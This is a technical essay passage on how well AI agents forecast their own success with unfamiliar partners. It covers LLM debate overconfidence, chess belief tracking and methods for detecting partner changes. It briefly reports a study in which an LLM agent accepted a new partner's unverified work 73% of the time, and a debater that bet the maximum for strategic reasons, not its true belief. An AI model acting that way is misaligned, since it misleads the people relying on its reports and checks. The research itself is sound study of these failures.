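If the agent succeeds in 8 of its first 20 tasks with B, its true success rate is probably between about 20% and 60%. Those 20 tasks are enough to reject a forecast of 80%, but not to choose between forecasts of 35% and 50%. Cao required at least 20 confident predictions before counting an agent's result. That is a reasonable minimum for finding very large errors, but too few for finding errors of 10 percentage points.

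Estimating overconfidence takes about as many tasks as estimating the success rate, but estimating AUROC takes more. With 8 successes and 12 failures, an agent whose forecasts are random will usually get an AUROC between about 0.24 and 0.76. With 40 successes and 60 failures, the range is still about 0.38 to 0.62.

ECE is also too high in small samples, because it counts random differences in either direction as errors. Suppose an agent makes 20 perfectly calibrated forecasts, four each at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. With a separate bin for each value, its ECE will average about 0.19. If the developer puts all 20 tasks in one bin, the average falls to about 0.08, but ECE then ignores differences between the forecasts. For a partner with few tasks, overconfidence is therefore more informative than ECE, and its sign shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

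These calculations treat every task as independent. Repeated forecasts during one attempt are not, since they share an outcome, so *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends resampling whole attempts when calculating an interval. If B stands for a type of user, several tasks with the same person are not fully independent either. With m tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, n tasks are worth only

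n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

tasks with different people. If 40 people do four tasks each and ρ is 0.1, the 160 tasks are worth about 123.

### Putting partners into groups

An agent with thousands of users may do only a few tasks with each, so the developer has to score groups of partners. Useful groups share something the agent could observe that might affect success, such as the partner's language, the model it runs on or how often it changes a request. Groups that are too broad hide the problem again. If B is grouped with three partners like A, and each does the same number of tasks, the group's success rate is 70% and a forecast of 80% looks only 10 points too high.

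The developer should choose the groups before looking at the results. Suppose the agent has the same 60% chance of success with each of 20 partners and does 10 tasks with each. Sorting the partners by their results and splitting them in the middle would produce two groups whose success rates differed by more than 20 points on average, purely by chance.

A partner can belong to several groups, such as people who write briefly and people who are new to the product. Forecasts are "multicalibrated" if they are calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to predictions of whether a language model's answer is right, with groups such as medical questions. The standard covers only the groups on the list, so if partners who change their requests are not on it,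 forecasts for them can be wrong by any amount.

Some methods look for groups automatically. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) groups cases that have similar internal representations in the model, and *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses a similar idea to find areas of over- and underconfidence that don't show up in overall scores. Neither can find a group if the behaviour that distinguishes it isn't reflected in the representations, and it probably won't be when the agent makes its forecast before meeting the partner.

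It is useful to report the worst group's score alongside the average, because a large error with a rare partner barely changes the average. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) divides each group's error by the group's share of the data before picking the largest, so the error for B is the full 40 points even if few of the tasks are with B.

However, the worst of many small groups will have a large error even if all the forecasts are right. With 20 groups of 20 tasks each and a true success rate of 40%, the largest error will typically exceed 20 points by chance. The developer can check for this by simulating outcomes from calibrated forecasts with the same group sizes. In the question-answering experiment above, the largest ECE at any step with enough data was 2.3 times the overall ECE, but simulated calibrated forecasts gave a typical ratio of 2.2. The ratio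 was therefore no evidence of a problem, although the signed errors were, because they rose steadily from the first step to the sixth.

Between scoring B alone and merging it with other partners, there is a compromise that gives B's own results more weight as they accumulate. Suppose success rates across partners average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If they roughly follow a beta distribution, a common model for probabilities, the best estimate for one partner is

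(successes + 3) / (tasks + 5).

The estimate for B is 50% after 2 successes in 5 tasks and 44% after 8 in 20. Both estimates assume that B comes from the same population as the other partners, which may not be true of an unfamiliar partner, so the developer should report the 8 successes in 20 tasks next to the estimate.

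## Testing self-assessment against an opponent

To measure overconfidence, a developer normally has to know how often the agent succeeded. That is hard for tasks such as arguing a case, where judges may disagree about who did better. Contests get around this problem. If one side must win and the other must lose, their true chances of winning sum to 100%, so the average success rate over both sides is 50% whoever wins. With forecasts f₁ and f₂ from the two sides in each of n contests,

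Overconfidence = Σ (f₁ + f₂ − 1) / 2n.

This formula doesn't use the contests' outcomes, and the 50% has no sampling error. But the result describes both sides together. A model that wins 70% of its contests is right to forecast 70%, so testing a single model this way requires pairing it with a copy of itself.

### Sixty debates in each of four conditions

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) applied this test to ten LLMs, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models debated six motions, such as whether voters should be able to recall US state governors. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each one, it privately bet between 0 and 100 to show its estimated chance of winning.

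Each side wrote its opening without seeing the other's. In later rounds, both could read all earlier speeches but not the one their opponent was writing. The table shows the mean forecast after each speech and how often both sides' final forecasts were above 75%.

| Condition | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
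| Identical copies, told they were equally able | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Debaters facing a different model were overconfident by 23 percentage points at the start and 33 at the end. Telling the models that they had exactly a 50% chance of winning corrected their average opening forecast, but the average still rose afterwards.

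The averages in that condition combine models that behaved differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, which offset models that opened above 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max then rose by about 18 points each and account for half of the average increase. The other eight rose on average from about 53% to 57%, though two of them, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, ended where they had started, at about 50%.

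The condition with visible bets is hard to interpret because the study's main text describes it as only implying a 50% chance, while the prompt in the appendix states the 50% outright. If the appendix is right, the same statement that brought private opening forecasts down to 50% left public ones at 63.5%.

In another variation, Prasad and Nguyen told models that their opponent was a highly skilled debater, when it was another copy of the same model. A model that believed this should have forecast less than 50%. The average opening forecast was 63.9%, almost the same as when the models knew they were facing an equal. It then rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1, so the description had some effect later on. This variation is close to the test proposed earlier, which was to describe a partner and check whether the forecast changes.

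Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise to 3 points. They still ended at 70%, which is 20 points too high.

### Whether both sides can be right to expect a win

Prasad and Nguyen call it a logical impossibility for both sides to put their chances above 75%. It would be impossible if the two sides had the same information. Two calibrated forecasters with different information can both expect to win the same debate, as in this invented example with three equally common kinds of debate:

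| Kind of debate | Winner | First side's forecast | Second side's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | Each side half the time | 75% | 75% |
| First side has the better case | First side | 75% | 0% |
| Second side has the better case | Second side | 0% | 75% |

Each side can tell when it is sure to lose, but cannot tell an even debate from one it is sure to win, so it forecasts 75% for both. It wins half of the even debates and all of those where it has the better case, which is 75% of the debates where it makes that forecast. Both sides are therefore perfectly calibrated, but in the even debates, which are a third of the total, their forecasts sum to 150%.

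They can't do this much more often. When calibrated forecasters put their chances at 75% or more, they lose at most a quarter of the time. Every debate in which both are that confident produces one confident loser. If J is the share of such debates, the number of confident forecasts per debate is at most 1 + J, so

J ≤ (1 + J)/4, which gives J ≤ 1/3.

The same limit follows from an inequality that *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) proves for any two forecasters of this kind. Both debaters were confident in 61.7% of debates between different models, far above the limit. For debates between copies, the rates were 35.0% and 33.3%, about at the limit, so they are not evidence of miscalibration.

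The averages are better evidence. In the invented example, the two forecasts sum to 150% in one kind of debate and 75% in each of the others, and the average sum is 100%. If forecasts are calibrated, their sum must average 100% however the information is divided. In debates between different models, the sum averaged about 146% after the opening speeches and 167% after the closing ones. In debates between copies of the same model, it rose from 128% to 150%.

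The rise is itself a sign of miscalibration. A debater can reasonably become more confident if its opponent argues badly, but across all debates, opponents' confidence should fall by the same amount, because the average chance of winning stays at 50%.

Differences in information should also have shrunk by the closing speech, when each side had read everything except its opponent's final speech. When bets were visible, the two sides had even more reason to agree. A theorem in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that two forecasters who start from the same assumptions must give an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Two debaters' forecasts of winning would then sum to 100% in every debate. Three rounds may be too few to reach that point, and the theorem assumes honest forecasts, which the betting rules did not encourage.

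### Judges, bets and older models

Six AI judges, two copies each of three models, also picked a winner for each debate between different models. They were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates and split three to three in 11.7%. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time. Prasad and Nguyen could not explain this imbalance, and they did not use the verdicts for their main findings.

The judges' leaning doesn't affect the sum test. If opponents of a motion win 72% of debates, the right average forecasts are 72% for them and 28% for the other side, which still sum to 100%. But without reliable verdicts, nobody can calculate a Brier score or AUROC for these forecasts, so we don't know whether the debaters could tell their strong performances from their weak ones better than chance.

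The bets are also an imperfect measure of what the models expected. According to the study's appendix, the winner received its own bet and its opponent's, while the loser forfeited its bet. If winners only got their own bet back, plus their opponent's, the most profitable bet is always zero. If they also gained an amount equal to their own bet, the most profitable bet is 100 whenever the chance of winning is above 50%. Neither payoff rule rewards a debater for betting its true probability of winning, as the Brier score would. One model wrote that it should bet the maximum because its copy would do the same.

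Such reasoning was probably not the main cause of the high bets. Another LLM compared each bet with the debater's private notes and found that 3.1% of the bets in debates between different models were higher than the notes justified. But only 39% of those notes contained a number, so many of the comparisons relied on interpreting words.

The opening level may also depend on the set-up. In a version with an extra rebuttal, forecasts rose from 49.7% to 58.6%. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that they started lower because only five of the ten models could follow the format. But the same five models had opened at about 73% against different models in the main experiment, and at 59% against copies. The rise during the debate is a more consistent finding than the opening level.

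The debates took place between February and May 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Newer models do not all err in the same direction when they judge their solo coding work, so these percentages can't predict how a current model would judge itself. The debates cost about $13 in total, so the test is cheap to repeat.

### Chess with a hidden royal piece

A contest can also test what an agent believes about its opponent. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a version of chess in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and estimated the probability that each enemy piece was royal. The software recorded which piece was actually royal, so this experiment needed neither judges nor the sum test.

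Joshi looked at captures where the model had assigned at least a 50% probability that the piece it was taking was royal. Capturing the royal piece ends the game, so this was also the model's probability that the move would win immediately.

| Model | Correct captures at 50% confidence or more |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a higher output limit | 4 of 10 |
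| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

The result of 1 in 62 comes from one small model, which was wrong in all 22 cases in a first batch of games and right in 1 of 40 in a second. The other samples are so small that only the top and bottom rows clearly differ.

The opponent was a fixed program that moved its royal status between pieces at partly random times. No method Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker, reliably beat giving every enemy piece an equal probability of being royal. A better player would therefore not have found the answer either. The models' mistake was to state high confidence about something they had almost no way of knowing, instead of spreading their probabilities evenly.

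Game results would not have revealed the mistake. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave one square a 70% chance of holding the royal piece, another 20% and a third 0%. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the royal one.

Getting better at a game does not necessarily correct such beliefs. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of good play earned more against its opponent, but still predicted the opponent's actions worse than a constant forecast (mean squared error of 0.131 versus 0.052). Separate models that were given a description of the opponent and trained directly on its action probabilities did beat a constant forecast.

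The chess result also depends on the model and the set-up. Joshi's follow-up, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), compared the Brier scores of models' stated beliefs with those of equal probabilities for every piece. With the original set-up and new games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was again worse than equal probabilities, by 0.053. With a rebuilt set-up on the same day, the difference was 0.010, too small to distinguish from zero. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the rebuilt set-up made several changes, including asking for the move and the belief separately and letting the model reason first. In a larger run with the rebuilt set-up, the model was worse than equal probabilities by 0.024.

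Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 scored slightly better than a forecast of equal probabilities would have, by 0.007 to 0.014. At the moment of capture, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about the same as equal probabilities, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score more than four times as high. Newer models seem to have mostly stopped making the worst of these errors, at least in this game against this opponent.

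### From opponents to cooperative partners

The sum test does not work for partners who share a goal, because they succeed or fail together. If an agent and its partner both forecast 90%, both can be right. Calibrated partners must have equal average forecasts over the same tasks, because both averages must match the same success rate. If the agent averages 80% and partner B averages 50%, at least one of them is off by 15 points or more, and the developer can know this before seeing any results. But if B also averages 80%, the check finds nothing, even if they succeed in only 40% of their tasks.

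A contest also measures overplacement, psychologists' term for overrating oneself relative to others, which *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) distinguishes from overconfidence. A debater that forecasts a 73% chance of winning may be judging its own speeches accurately and underrating its opponent's. An agent that underrates others in this way would be too pessimistic about working with a capable partner, because it would expect too little help. Results from debates therefore don't show whether an agent will be overconfident with B, or by how much.

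Neither the debates nor the chess games compared familiar opponents with unfamiliar ones. The debaters started out 9 points more confident against different models than against copies of themselves, but only those facing copies had been told that their opponent was equally able. That information could explain the whole difference.

The check on rising forecasts still works against an opponent, because it doesn't depend on who wins. Over a fixed set of tasks, a calibrated agent's average forecast should be the same at the start and at the end, whether its partner is helping or opposing it. If an agent working with B averages 60% after the first message and 75% after the last, at least one of those averages is wrong by 7.5 points or more. Tasks that end early have to stay in the later average, as with other forecasts made during an attempt.

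## Detecting that the partner is not the one expected

An agent that has just met partner B has no results with B yet, so it can't score its forecasts. But it can compare B's behavior with the predictions of its partner model. If that model still describes A, there is a partner mismatch, and the agent's 80% forecast is about the wrong partner.

### Choosing from a list of types

Many agents built for ad hoc teamwork keep a list of partner types. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a program that takes the interaction history and gives a probability for each action the partner might take next. Experts can write the types by hand, or developers can learn them from data. Mirsky and colleagues mention a project that took its types from students' solutions to an assignment.

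The agent starts with a probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(type | history) = P(type) × L(type) / Σ P(type′) × L(type′).

Here L(type) is the product of the probabilities of the partner's actual actions under that type, and the sum is over every type on the list.

These probabilities always sum to 1, so they can only compare the listed types with one another. Suppose the list has two types. Type X chooses action *a* 90% of the time, and type Y chooses it 50% of the time. The real partner chooses it 130 times in 200. Then

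ln(L(Y) / L(X)) = 130 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 70 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 36.

The evidence favours Y over X by a factor of about e³⁶, so an agent that started with equal probabilities would be practically certain of Y. But Y predicts 100 ± 7 choices of *a*. The observed 130 is 4.2 standard deviations too high, and a partner of type Y would produce a result that far from 100 only about three times in 100,000. X fits even worse, since it predicts 180 ± 4. Both types are wrong, but the agent's probabilities don't show this, because dividing the likelihoods by their sum keeps only how well each type fits relative to the other. If the partner carries on in the same way, the agent will become more certain of Y.

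One remedy is to add a catch-all type. In this example, it could be a partner that chooses *a* at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The evidence would favour this type over Y by almost 800 to one. This works because the rate is the only thing the agent has to learn. A real partner's next action can depend on everything that has happened so far, and a catch-all that allowed for every such pattern would give each one very little probability. The agent could then need an enormous number of observations before it favoured the catch-all over a wrong type.

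### Testing a partner model without a rival

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, test whether a single partner model could have produced the partner's actions, without comparing it with another model. The test repeats these steps during the interaction:

1. The agent adds the partner's latest action to the observed sequence.
2. It draws an action from the partner model's probabilities for the same moment and adds it to a reference sequence.
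3. It draws further actions in the same way to extend a set of simulated sequences, usually 50.
4. It scores how well each sequence fits the model, subtracts the reference sequence's score, and averages this difference over all moments so far.
5. It fits a curve to the differences for the simulated sequences, which show how much the result varies when the model is right. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side.
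6. It calculates p ≈ f(q) / f(μ), where f is the height of the curve, q is the difference for the observed sequence and μ is the position of the curve's peak. If p is below 0.01, it rejects the model.

This p is a ratio of the curve's heights, while an ordinary p-value is an area under its tail. With a symmetrical bell curve, the test rejects a model at about 3.0 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary two-sided test at the 1% level.

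The choice of score matters a lot. The table applies Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's three scores to type Y in the example above. The names are informal.

| Score | Calculation | Expected if Y is right | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative probability | The probability of the observed action divided by that of the likeliest action, averaged over time | 1 | 1 |
| Probability gap | 1 minus the average difference between the probability of the observed action and that of an action drawn from the model | 1 | 1 |
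| Frequency overlap | The smaller of each action's observed frequency and its average predicted probability, summed over actions | About 0.97 | 0.85 |

Y gives both actions the same probability, so every sequence scores perfectly on relative probability and probability gap. Only frequency overlap can reveal that Y is wrong. For type X, relative probability works well, with an expected score of 0.91 and an observed score of 0.69.

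In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's main experiment, frequency overlap was the score that failed. The partners' action probabilities changed at random at every step, so all partners had nearly the same frequencies in the long run. Adding either of the other scores largely fixed this, though the combination with probability gap was slow when there were many possible actions. An agent that doesn't know how its partner will differ from the model is therefore safer using several scores.

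With suitable scores, the test was right at nearly every step, whether the partner had 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds. But these interactions lasted 10,000 steps, far longer than most conversations, and average accuracy over so many steps is a poor measure of how quickly the test rejects a wrong model. A test that took 500 steps to reject a wrong model and was right from then on would be 95% accurate. In the example with Y, even a test that simply counted how often the partner chose *a* would need about 160 actions to have an 80% chance of rejecting Y at a threshold of three standard deviations.

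### Differences the agent never brings out

The test did worse in a second experiment, in which partners adapted to the agent's choices in 78 simple games. It usually accepted correct models, but its accuracy on wrong ones was mixed. Some of these partners followed a decision tree whose branches depended on the agent's past actions. If the model was wrong only about a branch that the agent's actions never led to, the partner's behavior provided no evidence of the error.

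When the agent acted at random, it saw more branches, and its accuracy at detecting wrong models improved significantly. Its accuracy stayed fairly low for partners controlled by neural networks. Some of those networks differed only very slightly from the model, so mistaking one for another would probably have done little harm.

An assistant can't act at random with a customer, but it can run small tests. Suppose partner A almost always confirms a travel date when the assistant repeats it, while partner B often changes it. An assistant that never repeats the date will see no difference between them until the booking is wrong. Delegation can also serve as a test. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* notes that handing work to a partner reveals its strengths, which stay hidden if the assistant takes the work over.

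### Making vaguer predictions when the model fits badly

Once an agent rejects its partner model, it needs a new model or a default plan. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a more gradual method for robots that move near people. The robot keeps its model of where a person is heading, but its predictions spread out when the model explains the person's movements badly. The probability that a person at position x makes movement u is

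P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β Q(x, u; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all possible movements u′. θ stands for the person's assumed goal, and Q is higher for movements that lead there more directly. Researchers usually interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. If β is zero, all movements are equally likely, and if it is very large, the person is almost certain to take the best one.

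The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β and updates it after every movement:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β, θ) × old b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, θ) × old b(β′).

Between updates, it also evens out these probabilities slightly so that older evidence gradually loses its influence.

In an invented example, a person can walk straight to the goal (Q = 0), turn slightly (Q = −1) or turn sharply (Q = −2), and the robot considers only two values of β.

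| Movement | Probability if β = 0.05 | Probability if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 35% | 99.995% |
| Slight turn | 33% | 0.005% |
| Sharp turn | 32% | Almost 0% |

A slight turn favours the low value by about 7,000 to one, while a step straight ahead favours the high value by only about three to one. The robot therefore loses confidence after one unexpected movement and needs about nine straight steps to regain it. In the real method, confidence changes less abruptly because there are also intermediate values and the method gives older evidence less weight.

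Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then simulated a small flying robot crossing the same space. They compared a robot that adapted β with two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the robot's model, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance from them. Both fixed robots came closer to them and arrived later. When people headed for a goal the robot did not know about, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

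The robot can also estimate β and the goal together. If β is low for every goal on its list, none of them explains the person's movements well, a problem that ordinary type probabilities cannot reveal.

Using the method to forecast success raises two problems. First, Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot, and the people in the recorded walks could not react, whereas a partner in a conversation reacts to most of what the agent says. Second, a low β means only that the partner is hard to predict. Such a partner may still be helpful, so the agent needs some estimate of what the partner can do before it can tell how far to lower its forecast.

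### Alarms for unfamiliar observations

An agent without a model of its partner's actions can still check whether its observations look unfamiliar. It can use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network usually reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger an alarm.

Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024), in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, trained an autoencoder on the combined observations of teams of one to three simulated robots. They set a threshold for its reconstruction error at the mean training error plus three standard deviations. The error exceeded this threshold when the team had four or five robots. In a separate cooking game, the error exceeded the threshold when one agent received only random noise as its observations.

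These changes are crude compared with a customer repeatedly changing a travel date. The researchers also averaged the error in the cooking game over the last ten rounds of training, so the result shows that the signal exists but not how quickly it would appear in one interaction.

An input could be unfamiliar enough to set off the alarm and still be usable, so the alarm did not mean that the team would fail. The robots also used the autoencoder to share information, and teams of four and five that did so clearly outperformed teams that did not communicate. Even teams of ten still had a small advantage. However, the robots had practised in these larger teams, so the experiment does not show how they would cope with an unexpected newcomer.

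A missed detection is more dangerous than a false alarm. If B states the wrong travel date in a normal, fluent message, the reconstruction error will probably be low.

### Partners who switch partway through

The partner can also change during a task, for example when a colleague takes over a customer's chat or a company updates the model behind another agent. Type probabilities can respond very slowly to such a change. In the earlier example, Y leads by a factor of e³⁶ after 200 actions. If the partner then starts behaving exactly like X, the logarithm of that lead shrinks by about 0.37 per action on average, so the agent would need about 100 more actions to consider the two types equally likely. One remedy, described by Mirsky and colleagues, is to let the probabilities drift back towards their starting values over time.

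Change-point detection allows for the possibility that the partner has changed. A common Bayesian version keeps a probability for each possible "run length", the number of steps since the last change. At every step, each run ends with a small probability H, called the hazard rate, and otherwise grows by one. The agent multiplies each run's probability by the probability of the new observation given the data from that run, then rescales the results to sum to 1. When the partner changes, long runs start to predict badly, and probability shifts to shorter ones.

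A lower H reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the partner starts as X and may switch to Y, and the agent raises an alarm when it considers a switch more likely than not. If H is 1/100, the agent detects a real switch after roughly eight or nine actions on average. Three consecutive actions other than *a* also trigger an alarm, and the chance that X produces such a run in any given three actions is one in 1,000. If H is 1/1,000, detection takes four or five actions longer, but a false alarm requires a run of about four, which has a chance of one in 10,000.

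Neural networks can also learn to detect when a teammate switches behavior. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) developed a neural network detector that takes as input an image-like record of how likely each teammate type has been over time. It outperformed existing Bayesian detectors in a game where a team of predators hunts prey. However, the agent was given all the types in advance and only had to detect when a teammate switched between them.

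*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors of behaviour changes on two simulated robot arms that share a workspace. One arm picks up and places an object. The other can help, compete for the object, get in the way or barely move, and it switches behaviour once per episode. After the switch, there were 2.34 collisions per episode without detection and an average of 1.11 with detection.

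The best detector that had to infer the partner's behaviour found 86% of switches within three steps (150 milliseconds). A version of the Bayesian run-length method found 58%, and the worst detector found 30%. Switches from helping to competing were the hardest to detect because helping and competing partners approach the object in similar ways. An agent most needs to notice these switches, since the partner's goal has changed while its movements still look familiar.

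The study reports that every detector found every switch within five steps, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures, where the slowest quarter of one detector's alarms came after six steps or more. Faster detection made little difference to safety, as collisions ranged only from 0.99 to 1.29 per episode across the detectors. In this setting, having any detector mattered much more than saving a step or two. All the learned detectors had trained on the same kinds of switch used in the test, so the results do not show how they would respond to a fifth behaviour.

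### Using surprise to trigger a new forecast

The methods so far detect a difference without producing a success forecast. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, connect the two. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA), simulates the task before the robot starts. It uses the simulations to forecast success and stores what the robot should observe at each step. During the task, it compares each observation e with the stored predictions by calculating a "surprise index":

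SI(e) = Σ P(e′), summed over all outcomes e′ that are less likely than e.

A low value means the observation was surprising. If the value falls below 0.05 for any feature the robot monitors, the algorithm runs new simulations from the current situation and reports a new forecast.

In the test, a simulated robot delivered cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and dust. When the obstacles moved without warning after ten steps, robots with ET-GOA completed significantly more of their 100 deliveries than robots that assessed themselves only at the start. When the obstacles did not move, the two groups did equally well. In another test, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared, so the method can also correct a forecast that has become too low.

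Conlon and colleagues changed the obstacles, not a partner. When the robot saw new craters, it could add them to its simulation. If an agent instead notices that B is behaving strangely but reruns its simulations with a partner model that still describes A, its new forecast will be about 80% again. Reassessing its chances doesn't help because the agent has learned nothing about B that it can put into the simulation.

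A threshold of 0.05 also does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose A makes no corrections in 70% of bookings, one in 20%, two in 7%, and three or more in 3%. The surprise index for two corrections is 0.03, because it leaves out the 7% chance of exactly two. The alarm would therefore go off whenever A made two or more corrections, which happens in 10% of bookings.

### LLM agents whose partner has changed

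Some recent studies test whether LLM agents respond to changes in a partner. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* plays a cooking game with unfamiliar partners. An LLM chooses tasks that take several steps, such as chopping or washing up, while a separate statistical program estimates which task the partner is doing. When the partner's recent actions are very unlikely under that estimate, the program interrupts the LLM and prompts it for a new plan.

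The program checks for this contradiction before it updates the estimate. If it updated first, the estimate might switch to a task that explained the new actions, and they would no longer look surprising. To limit false alarms, the program interrupts only if its estimate has been stable and confident, the agent is in the middle of a task, and enough time has passed since the last interruption.

In an open kitchen, these interruptions helped to reduce the belief-action gap from 0.41 to 0.20, compared with an earlier LLM agent that does not revise its beliefs during play. This gap is the share of decisions in which the agent correctly identified the partner's task but chose something that did not complement it. Simpler triggers could achieve similar scores with many more interruptions, as these results with one group of partners show:

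| When the agent makes a new plan | New plans per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| When the partner contradicts the estimate | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| When another LLM recommends it | 119 | 1,480 |
| When the partner finishes a task or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |

The scores vary too much between games to rank the triggers. With another group of partners in the same kitchen, planning every ten steps scored 515, compared with 337 for the contradiction test. The safeguards against false alarms may also cause missed detections. A partner who fits none of the listed tasks could keep the estimate unstable, and the program would then never interrupt.

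*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) examines what LLM agents do without a separate detector. It gives 13 models 1,000 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same correct answer, but in one a colleague gives incomplete or irrelevant evidence, or misses the first request. Models that did about equally well with reliable colleagues sometimes differed substantially with unreliable ones, and they often failed to ask the follow-up question that would have corrected the problem. The paired design is useful for testing detection because only the colleague's behaviour changes, so a drop in success cannot come from a harder task.

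Telling an agent that its partner has changed may not be enough. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-6-Luna agent accepted a new partner's unverified work 73% of the time, whether or not it had learned of the replacement.

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that LLMs can sometimes identify the family of the model they are talking to, and do best with their own family. But even a model the agent recognises may be an unfamiliar partner if it has new instructions.

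### False alarms, delays and the wrong differences

An agent can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but the partner may do damage in the meantime. Suppose 90% of partners are type A, who correct themselves in 10% of their messages, and 10% are type B, who do so in 30%. The agent succeeds in 80% of tasks with type A and 40% with type B. It counts the partner's corrections and raises an alarm if there are too many.

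| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms with partners like A | Partners like B detected | Share of alarms that are correct | Success rate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more corrections in 10 messages | 26% | 85% | 26% | 69% |
| 5 or more in 20 | 4% | 76% | 66% | 54% |
| 7 or more in 30 | 3% | 84% | 78% | 49% |

The quickest rule detects most partners like B, but about three-quarters of its alarms are false. An agent that cut its forecast to 40% after every alarm would be underconfident by 29 points on those tasks. Waiting for 30 messages makes the alarms much more reliable, but many tasks would be over by then.

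Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If errors follow a bell curve and each check is independent, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 740 checks. An agent that checks 200 times during a task has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm, and monitoring more features raises that chance. Developers should measure false alarms per task as well as per check, and report detection delay separately. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar conditions, includes false-positive rate and detection delay alongside AUROC, because a detector that ranks conditions well may still warn too late.

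A detector can also correctly flag a difference that doesn't affect the task. If B writes in lower case and changes travel dates, only the second habit threatens the booking. A developer can use past tasks to find which habits go with failure, then give those more weight. This reduces alarms about harmless differences, but it can only identify harmful behaviour that an earlier partner has shown. A general alarm for unfamiliar behaviour is still a useful reason to ask a question or run a probe, even if it is too unspecific to justify a large change in the forecast.

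### Partners who adapt to the agent

Many early partner models assumed fixed behaviour because it is easier to track (Albrecht and Stone, 2018, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*). Later methods allow for more change, but Mirsky and colleagues' 2022 survey of ad hoc teamwork found that most approaches were still not designed for partners who adapt.

A partner that adapts can change its actions and still be behaving as expected. For example, a customer who learns that the assistant always asks for a booking number may start to give it straight away. A partner model that included this kind of learning would have predicted the change and should not trigger an alarm, but a model that assumed fixed behaviour might. *Beyond Successful Play* uses opponents with known rules for updating their behaviour, so it can score an LLM's predictions of them directly instead of inferring the quality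 of those predictions from the LLM's winnings.

The agent can also cause the change it detects. If it responds to an alarm by asking B to confirm every detail, B may become impatient and give shorter answers, which could trigger another alarm. To distinguish this effect from an unexpected partner, the detector has to compare B's answers with those of earlier partners who were asked the same questions.

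An agent can miss a partner's slow adaptation if it keeps updating its idea of normal behaviour. Suppose a partner fully answers 90% of the agent's questions, and this share falls by 1 percentage point a day for 40 days. With 50 questions a day, the difference between consecutive days has a standard error of 6 to 10 points, so comparing each day with the previous one would almost never reveal the decline. Comparing each day with the first week would reveal it well before the 40 days were over. An agent that works with the same partner for a long time therefore needs a fixed sample of that partner's early behaviour as well as a recent sample.

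## Revising and correcting the forecast

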